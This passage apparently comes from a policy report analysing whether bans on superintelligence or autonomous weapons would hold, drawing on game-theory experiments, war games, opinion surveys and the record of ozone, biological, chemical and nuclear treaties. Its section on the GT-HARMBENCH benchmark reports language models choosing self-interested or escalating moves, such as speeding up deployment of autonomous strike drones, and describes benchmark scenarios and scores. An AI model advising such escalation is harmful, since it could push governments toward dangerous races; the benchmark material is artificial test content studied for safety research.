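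The limit on training runs is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the draft would allow. A new run of that size would break the agreement without threatening anyone's survival, and few governments would risk war over it. But if governments ignored such breaches, an offender could exceed the limit by a little more each time. A graduated response, from a demand for inspection to chip restrictions and then sabotage, would let states penalise a small breach without choosing between war and doing nothing.

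## Experiments, war games and surveys

The models in the previous sections assume that states know their payoffs and act on them. In experiments, researchers set the payoffs and observe whether players act on them. Surveys provide some evidence about the payoffs themselves by asking people how likely a catastrophe is and how much it matters to stay ahead of a rival. Almost none of the participants in these studies would decide whether a state permits or bans a technology.

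### Catastrophe games with a known or unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested Barrett's theory of known and unknown danger points on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips.

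If all ten students bought 15 chips, each spent €6 and got back €7.50. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 would save the €6 but lose €15.75, so nobody gained by leaving the agreement. If nobody else bought any, buying was pointless. The game was therefore a ten-player stag hunt.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, an extra €1 chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.20 to the student who bought the chip and €2 to the whole group, so the game became a prisoner's dilemma.

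| Version | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold known, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold unknown, loss known | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold and loss both unknown | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Before buying, the students proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made nonbinding pledges to buy a number of chips. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Promises were therefore not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, though the experiment can't show how much communication helped in the stag hunt because every version included it. A government's declaration that it will hold back is thus most believable when holding back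 is already in its interest.

Even in the stag hunt, one person could make a group fail. Of the 200 students who knew the threshold, only two bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, but each caused the catastrophe for their whole group. A ban would be just as vulnerable if a single holdout could ruin it.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups in these experiments cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Warnings of an AI catastrophe might therefore produce some restraint even if scientists can't say where the danger begins, but probably not enough to avoid the catastrophe.

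The students were all in the same position, and a student who held back gained only the money saved. A state that broke an AI ban might also gain power over the states that kept it. The students' high success rate with a known threshold therefore probably overstates how well rival states would do.

### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing companies. 340 participants completed the experiment. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

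Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, but they created a risk of a setback that wiped out the earnings of a player who won or tied. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The next table, calculated from these rules, gives a player's expected payoff if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game |
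|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt |

At a maximum risk of 60%, a player limited to these two fixed strategies should choose Safe if at least 68% sure that the rival will too. At a maximum risk of 90%, being 3% sure is enough. Players could change course each round, but the researchers' own analysis, which includes strategies that copy the rival's last move, also predicts safer play at 90%.

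The players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and at 90%. This was the comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and it showed no effect. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In the 10% race, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (The paper's regressions and effect sizes agree on this, though one of its captions states the opposite.)

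The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

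The researchers chose these analyses after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn against treating the associations as causal. If governments behaved like these players, evidence that a rival was complying would help a ban more than evidence that the danger was greater. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes states hold back. The experiment also gave players no way to stop the race.

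### War games

War games allow more choices than laboratory experiments, including negotiation, spying and deception. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games held over four years and found that players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. Unexpected crises could change the direction of a race, and cybersecurity mattered because a lead was hard to keep if rivals could steal the technology.

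These patterns come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison. They suggest that people playing rival powers will consider restraint, but they don't show how often states would choose it or whether a crisis causes it. Facilitators also decide how dangerous the technology is and how the other side's moves turn out, so a game can reflect their assumptions as much as the players' judgement.

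In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior American officials who must respond to an AI crisis. The exercises can reveal which options officials might overlook or which information they would want first. Because everyone represents the same government, the exercises can't show whether two rival governments would reach or keep a ban.

### Language models as players

Governments may also ask AI systems for advice on these choices. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 large language models on 1,535 scenarios based on a public database of AI risks. In each scenario, two players in a dangerous situation choose at the same time, and their payoffs match one of six standard games. The researchers usually had a model play both sides, and counted how often it made the choice with the highest combined payoff.

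In one benchmark scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister can commit to verifiable limits or speed up deployment, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. The two models differed in the same way across the benchmark.

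| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A model with a high score does not necessarily give a government good advice. In the drone scenario, Claude's choice benefits the two countries together, while Grok's benefits the state that asked. The stag hunt scores are more relevant to a ban, because a model that recommends development in a stag hunt could help destroy a ban that both governments wanted.

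A model's advice could also depend on how an official describes the problem. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models chose the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken less often, by about 11 percentage points on average. When they showed models only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who gave a model one of this report's payoff tables might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the same situation in words.

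The researchers then told six of the models about arrangements that might help the two sides cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side had the largest effect, raising the share of best joint choices by 31 percentage points. In chicken, however, contracts raised the share of games in which both sides crashed from 6% to 38%, and an exchange of messages raised it to 26%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. Reassurance could weaken a ban between states for the same reason.

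None of this shows what a state would choose. The models are given the payoffs in a prompt and lose nothing if they choose badly, whereas a government has to work out its own payoffs and bear the consequences. The choices may also go out of date quickly, since providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers could repeat their tests. A ban could be at risk if two governments consulted different models about the same agreement and received opposite recommendations. When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, results were about six percentage points worse on average.

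### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers to support their model's 15% risk of losing control in a race. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of losing control permanently. Those percentages are shares of researchers, whereas the model's 15% is the probability of losing control. About half or more of the researchers put the chance below 10%, so the typical estimate is lower than the model's. At a 10% risk, two equal rivals would keep a mutual ban only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than 2.2 times the value of winning, compared with 1.6 times at 15%.

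Survey respondents also answer a different question from the one a government faces. A researcher who expects strict regulation might give a low estimate of the overall risk and still think an unrestricted race would probably end in disaster. Gan's formulas, for example, need a separate estimate for each number of developers. They also need a value for winning, a political judgement that AI researchers have no special authority to make.

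### Public support when a rival might continue

Polls in the United States have found broad support for slowing AI since at least 2023, when 71% of respondents in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) favoured government regulation that slows AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. A majority also expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway.

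These questions omit what other countries would do. Someone who supports a pause might want the United States to stop even if China doesn't, or might be assuming that China would stop too. Two more questions would distinguish these views.

| Support a ban if China bans? | Support a ban if China continues? | What the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Banning is dominant |
| Yes | No | Stag hunt |
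| No | Yes | Chicken |
| No | No | Permitting is dominant |

If 64% of people support a pause in general, they could all belong in the first row or all in the second. Evidence of Chinese compliance would matter only to those in the second row.

Some American surveys come closer to this test by mentioning China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reported that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead. This suggests that many voters' support for restraint doesn't depend on China, though the question was about stricter regulation and they might not accept a complete ban on the same terms.

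A survey by America's New Majority Project, a politically partisan organisation, put more emphasis on the Chinese threat. The organisation reported that, when asked which was the greater danger to American safety, more respondents chose Chinese leadership in AI than rapid American development. Mentioning the threat also weakened support for restrictions, although those who wanted rapid development were still a minority. Together, the two surveys show that mentioning China can change the result of a poll on AI restrictions, but because they differ in wording and sponsor, they can't show how many people changed their minds because of China.

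Most Americans also want the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported on a representative survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% rated it 10. The results were almost identical when people rated how concerned they would be if China led. People can hold these views and still support a mutual ban, since neither question covered the case in which both countries stopped.

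There is less evidence from China, and it comes from unusual groups. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* asked students at elite Chinese universities about the risks of AI. About 26% thought AI would develop safely however much China and the United States cooperated. The students were less supportive of a pause than Americans in two 2023 polls, where 51% to 61% backed one. The forum version of *Survey* also cites a separate Chinese survey in which only 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

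That result doesn't mean that Chinese respondents would reject a mutual ban on superintelligence. An American open letter proposed the pause in 2023, when American companies had the most advanced models. A Chinese respondent might have thought that China should keep working to catch up, or that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous. Elite students may come to hold influential positions, but their answers are weak evidence of what China's present leaders would accept.

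Support for military AI in general is a poor guide to support for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries. Americans gave six military uses of AI an average rating of 4.9 on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses included analysing satellite images, planning evacuations and identifying possible targets for air strikes. Someone could approve of all these and still object to a weapon that attacks without human authorisation.

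### Whether rising concern makes a ban more stable

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to their self-interest than people assume. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that governments later created. In the model, a ban becomes more stable if a government raises its estimate of the harm a catastrophe would do and everything else stays the same, but it is less clear whether the evidence shows such a rise.

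Much of the cited polling comes from 2023, when 43% of respondents in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI threatened humanity. These figures show that concern was high at the time, but they don't establish a trend. Support for a pause has hardly changed, if the polls are comparable. The Jamestown Foundation notes that 58% to 61% of Americans supported one in YouGov's 2023 poll, depending on how the question was framed. The later figure of 64% came from a different question about a different kind of pause.

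Other payoffs may also have changed. A technology that seems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may also seem more valuable to control. In the RAND survey, people who said they were more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership, even after controlling for age, sex and education. This doesn't prove that learning about AI changed their views, but it is consistent with fear of the technology and the desire to lead in it growing together.

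The model can show how this might cancel out the effect of greater fear. Suppose two equal rivals put the winner's advantage at 0.7 and the cost of catastrophe at 1. The cost is above the threshold of 0.8, so a mutual ban is stable. If progress in AI raises the winner's advantage to 1 and the cost of catastrophe to 1.5, the threshold rises to 1.6. The ban is then no longer stable, because the governments have more reason to race even though they fear a catastrophe 50% more.

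The policies that Roussel and colleagues cite are also weak evidence that governments want to stop development. A government may create a safety institute or ask companies to share test results because it hopes to develop the technology more safely, or even to make continued development acceptable to the public. President Trump revoked one of their examples, the American executive order of 2023, in January 2025.

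A senior official can also share the public's concern but still reject a pause because he expects a rival not to pause. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This reasoning fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a state develops the technology if it expects its rival to. To tell which game he had in mind, someone would have to ask whether the United States would pause if China did.

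Public alarm can still affect the decision if leaders suffer politically for ignoring it. Gan's baseline payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with 2.5 for a mutual ban, 3.2 for developing alone, 0.6 for banning alone and 1.0 for a race. If voters punish a government for permitting the technology whatever its rival does, a penalty of 0.5 turns the game into chicken, and a penalty of 1 would make a ban dominant.

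If voters instead punished development only when the rival had stopped, a penalty of 1 would turn the same game into a stag hunt. The public would then support a treaty but allow its government to race if there were none. How public concern affects a ban therefore depends on how people answer the two questions about China, as well as on how many are worried.

The outcome also depends on whether leaders in both countries face the same pressure. If pressure from American voters reduced the payoff from development by 1 in all circumstances and China's leaders faced no such pressure, the United States would ban the technology and China would develop it, as in the earlier example where only one state wanted the ban.

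## The record of earlier technology bans

Governments that joined earlier bans faced real consequences, unlike the players in an experiment. But no experimenter set their payoffs, and a historian who infers a government's preferences from its actions can make almost any game fit those actions. The best evidence of a government's preferences is what its officials calculated or wrote before they chose. There is a lot of this evidence for ozone-depleting chemicals and very little for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

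### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to eliminate them.

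*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures that Barrett had collected. The EPA estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion in benefits if it made the cuts alone and $3,575 billion if the other parties made them too. It estimated the cost at $21 billion either way. The table shows the net benefit in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Others do nothing | Others comply |
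|---|---|---|
| **United States does nothing** | 0 | 2,202 |
| **United States complies** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The figure of 2,202 is the benefit of joint action minus the benefit of the United States acting alone, not an EPA estimate. The subtraction assumes that American cuts are worth as much when other countries also cut. The conclusion that a ban was the dominant strategy for the United States hardly depends on this assumption. If others complied, the United States would still gain by complying as long as its own cuts were worth more than $21 billion, or 1.5% of their value when it acted alone.

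Higher cost estimates don't change this result. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool*, a study critical of the full phase-out, put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. The upper figure is about 7% of the EPA's estimate of the benefit from acting alone, though the two use different years' dollars. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the American cost at about $2 billion a year. The benefits are less certain, because they depend on a low discount rate and on projections of skin cancer and cataracts up to 2165. But the EPA would have had to overstate the benefit of acting alone by a factor of 65 for the ban to lose money.

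American conduct mostly fits these payoffs. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978 without waiting for Europe. In 1982, however, members of its delegation to the international talks said they would not have supported that ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The calculation then changed because scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and because American companies had made progress on substitutes by 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support an international freeze.

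In a 2008 response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw criticised the reliance on cost-benefit analysis. The sequence of events partly supports both. According to Sunstein, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers settled a dispute inside the Reagan administration, but the Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. The study's figures may have mattered mainly because they were consistent with what the public and much of industry had come to accept.

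### Why a dominant ban still needed a treaty

If the United States had acted alone, it would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the Montreal Protocol. By 2100 the losses would be 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Acting alone would make little difference by then because other countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown.

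Other governments had different payoffs. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and the European Community wanted a freeze instead of a 50% cut. Sunstein thinks many states would make large cuts only if others did, which is a stag hunt. Poorer countries expected to need more refrigeration and didn't think the cuts were worth making without payment. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had caused over 90% of the problem. Barrett lists ozone protection among the problems that roughly resemble a prisoner's dilemma, and Sunstein denies that it had this structure, but both descriptions can be right for different countries.

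The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs of reluctant states by giving poorer countries a ten-year delay and, from 1990, money to cover their costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). On the EPA's figures, that is about a thousandth of what the United States alone gained from other countries' cuts. This small sum was enough because substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were cheap.

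Members also agreed to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, but never had to impose the ban. Barrett credits the threat with much of the treaty's success. He notes that members dropped a further plan to restrict goods made using CFCs because experts thought it impracticable. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties indicated, mostly by implication, that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett says this worked.

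Verification of the Montreal Protocol relied partly on measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Detection took years, but a few factories could not do irreversible damage in that time. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an advocacy institute, credits the treaty with saving the ozone layer and now with slowing climate change.

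### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research. He asked for no promise in return, and the State Department's history of the period calls the decision unilateral. The United States then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other states but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

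The United States had little use for biological weapons. Their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to fear that poorer states would learn from its research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Renouncing the weapons had diplomatic value too. Charles Yost, the American representative to the United Nations, expected considerable difficulties for his delegation if Washington left its position unsettled, according to a letter summarised in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

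The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed thousands of people. Two explanations are plausible, and each implies a different game. The rankings below are reconstructions, with 4 as a state's best outcome.

| State | Both ban | Permit alone | Ban alone | Both permit |
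|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soviet Union, if it wanted the weapons in any case | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Soviet Union, if it only feared American cheating | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Banning is the dominant strategy for the United States in the first row. If the second row is right, permitting was dominant for the Soviet Union, and the convention gave it cover for a programme it wanted anyway. If the third row is right, the Soviet Union would have complied with the ban had it believed that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991, which supports the third row for some officials. The size of the Soviet programme, and its expansion just after the United States had destroyed its stocks, fit the second row better.

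Inspections would have helped only in the third row, by reassuring the Soviet Union. In the second row, the Soviet Union would have refused them, and it did later resist access to military sites. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on mutual visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

Detection came slowly and partly by luck. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Even counting the leak as the first finding, detection took six years from the start of Biopreparat. At an average of one finding every six years, the chance of a finding within 12 months is 15%, less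 than half the 32% that deterred a breakout in Gan's baseline. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that a ban without inspections may leave the chance of detection far too low to deter violations.

The United States could tolerate this because the Soviet advantage was never decisive. It had in effect banned the weapons unilaterally, but its nuclear arsenal still protected it. A state that unilaterally banned superintelligence would be similarly protected only if nuclear weapons could still deter a rival that had superintelligence.

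Nixon's exemption for defensive research (National Security Archive, 2001) also left some danger in the United States. In 2001, anthrax sent through the post killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent it, although a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. A ban on superintelligence that exempted safety research on dangerous systems would have a similar weakness.

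### Chemical weapons

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently in the same decision. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, he kept them "to deter the use of chemical weapons by other nations" and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He also reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first. This resembles the policy of a state in a stag hunt. But keeping a stockpile is not a ban, so the policy doesn't show whether the United States would have given up its weapons if the Soviet Union had.

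Armies with gas masks and their own chemical weapons gain little from attacking each other with gas. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had chemical weapons and did not use them against each other in battle. Governments have more often used gas on people who could not retaliate with it, as Italy did in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran and the Kurds. Against such opponents, using gas can look like the better choice whatever they do.

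The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects industrial plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory, though none has. Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, a measure similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. American chemical companies, which stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, lobbied for ratification.

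By then the United States wanted the ban more than it had in 1969. In 1991 President Bush announced that once the convention took effect, the country would not use chemical weapons even to respond to a chemical attack. Inspectors have since verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, years after the deadline.

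Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and probably more than a thousand, in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything it had. International investigators later found the Syrian government responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Inspectors could not have removed chlorine from the country because it is an ordinary industrial chemical.

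Enforcement was weak because the great powers disagreed about it. Russia used its veto to end the United Nations inquiry that was assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria. The United States struck a Syrian air base after a chemical attack in 2017, and struck Syria again with Britain and France after another in 2018. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. None of these measures removed the hidden chemical stocks, and inspectors got fuller cooperation only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

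Syria's violations did not lead other states to rearm. An attack in a civil war gave them no reason to fear for their security, so states that had destroyed their stocks still had no use for new ones.

An army can make autonomous weapons from civilian products, just as Syria made chemical weapons from chlorine. As with chemical weapons, their use may be easier to detect than their possession, and their most likely victims may be people who have no comparable weapons and so cannot protect themselves by offering restraint in return. But autonomous weapons could be far more useful than gas against a well-equipped enemy, which would remove one of the main reasons large armies accepted the chemical ban.

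### Nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

Many other states faced regional stag hunts. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and each responded to the other's progress, until both tested weapons in May 1998. India and Pakistan's behaviour fits either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

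Alliances changed other states' payoffs. West Germany faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but American protection made it less dangerous to go without its own nuclear weapons. It still needed persuading to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the State Department's history describes a debate within the Nixon administration over whether to press West Germany and other European governments to do so. A state would similarly lose less by banning superintelligence if an ally could protect it from rivals that had not banned it.

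Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first checked only what members declared. Iraq ran a secret programme alongside its declared one, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on stronger inspection rights, which members could choose to accept. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts in 1992, but enforcement failed, and the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Military force has also disrupted inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

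In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban one class of nuclear weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. Later treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons but did not ban them. The last of these, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

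A complete ban made one part of the inspectors' work simpler, because a single confirmed missile was enough to prove a breach. Under a treaty that allows some missiles, inspectors have to count them all. The simpler test helps when inspectors can recognise the banned item, as they often could with missiles. But Coe and Vaynman pointed out that a small hidden stock matters more under a complete ban.

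What happened after these treaties ended is a useful test of whether they had restrained anyone.

| Treaty | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The United States left in 2002 | It began placing interceptors in Alaska in 2004 |
| START I | It expired in December 2009 | Inspections stopped for over a year, until New START replaced it |
| INF Treaty | The United States left on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of a breach | It tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later |
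| New START | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Inspections, paused in 2020, never resumed |

The first and third treaties evidently stopped the United States from doing something it wanted to do. The gap after START I had less effect, since both sides were negotiating a successor and neither expected the other to build up quickly. After Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but the United States found this harder to check without inspections. Both governments could tolerate this uncertainty for a while, because even a large breach would not have let either disarm the other in a first strike.

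The INF Treaty also shows how a two-state ban can weaken when a third state becomes more capable. American officials objected that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned types. A ban on superintelligence between the United States and China would face the same problem if other states caught up, even if both countries complied.

### What AI shares with each case

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
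|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Minor | Low for a nuclear power | High against unprotected people, low against prepared armies | Very high |
| Ease of detection | Easy in total, slower by source | Very hard | Moderate for stockpiles, hard for civilian chemicals | Fairly easy for large plants and missiles, hard for warheads |
| Harm shared by all | High and gradual | Possible if a contagious agent escapes | Low | Low from possession, potentially global from war |
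| States able to make them | Few at first, then many | Many | Many | Dozens with enough time, nine with weapons |
| Closest game | Harmony for the United States, other games elsewhere | One-sided dominant ban | Stag hunt between equals, not against the defenceless | Regional stag hunts and a repeated superpower dilemma |

Superintelligence most resembles the ozone problem in that the harm would be shared. If governments came to expect losses 65 times the cost of acting alone, as the EPA did for skin cancer, a ban could be a dominant strategy for them too. But scientists had measured ozone loss before the treaty, whereas nobody has observed the feared catastrophe from AI. CFCs also had substitutes that did nearly the same job. Narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits expected from superintelligence, such as help with medical research, but not a decisive military lead.

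Superintelligence is closest to nuclear weapons in military value, and today's large data centres make it somewhat similar to detect. If a small laboratory could eventually do the necessary computing, detecting it would be more like detecting biological weapons. A ban that inspectors could check at first might then depend mainly on trust between states.

The nuclear record may also understate the danger of breaching an AI ban. The superpowers could wait years before answering a violation because each could survive an attack and retaliate. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, and it responded by leaving the treaty five years later. If superintelligence gave the first state to build it a decisive advantage, other governments would have no time for such a dispute.

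### Why high compliance can mislead

Barrett notes that states have an excellent record of complying with the treaties they join. But states choose which treaties to join, and he suggests that they may sign only treaties that require what they would do anyway, or may agree to obligations so weak that no state is tempted to break them. He cites work by George Downs and colleagues that makes this argument.

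An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 80 of 100 states would ban a technology even without a treaty and 20 would not. All 80 sign and comply. Another 10 sign, but only 5 of them comply. The treaty then has 90 members and a compliance rate of 94%, but it has changed the behaviour of only 5 states.

Barrett describes compliance with the 1992 climate convention as perfect, but points out that the convention did not require any country to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require cuts from some members. The United States refused to join, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it would have to impose this penalty on itself, and it could first negotiate a more generous target for that period.

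The ozone record has the same problem. Many countries cut CFCs before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and by more than it required, so they might have made the cuts without it. Sunstein cautions that they may also have been anticipating the treaty, since the negotiations spread information about the danger and companies invested in substitutes because they expected a worldwide market. A treaty can therefore change behaviour before it binds anyone, and comparing emissions before and after it took effect would miss this influence.

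Selection effects can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments accept intrusive inspections mainly when they expect a rival to be tempted to cheat, as the superpowers did with missiles. Governments left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly because the United States thought it had little to lose. Inspections may therefore have prevented many breaches even if treaties with strict inspections have as many disputes as treaties with none.

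The most informative cases are states that had something to give up. Of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only eight declared a stockpile, and Syria was one of them. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never seriously tried to build a bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining in 1991, which makes it stronger evidence than a hundred states that never tried. Even so, its choice may owe more to the end of apartheid and of the wars on its borders than to the treaty. Almost every government could likewise join a ban on superintelligence, since few can build it and most would give up little by signing. Their signatures would be almost no evidence of whether the United States and China would comply.

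## What governments are doing about superintelligence and autonomous weapons

Neither the United States nor China has banned the development of superintelligence, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. But by late November 2026, the two governments were talking about the dangers of AI, and about 100 states wanted binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets. These actions give some evidence of how governments rank the possible outcomes, though much of it is consistent with more than one game.

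### Proposals to ban or slow superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call for a ban, but it does not bind any government. Scher and colleagues say that developers who race despite fearing a catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem. They point to Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. A government that reasoned the same way would permit the technology whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

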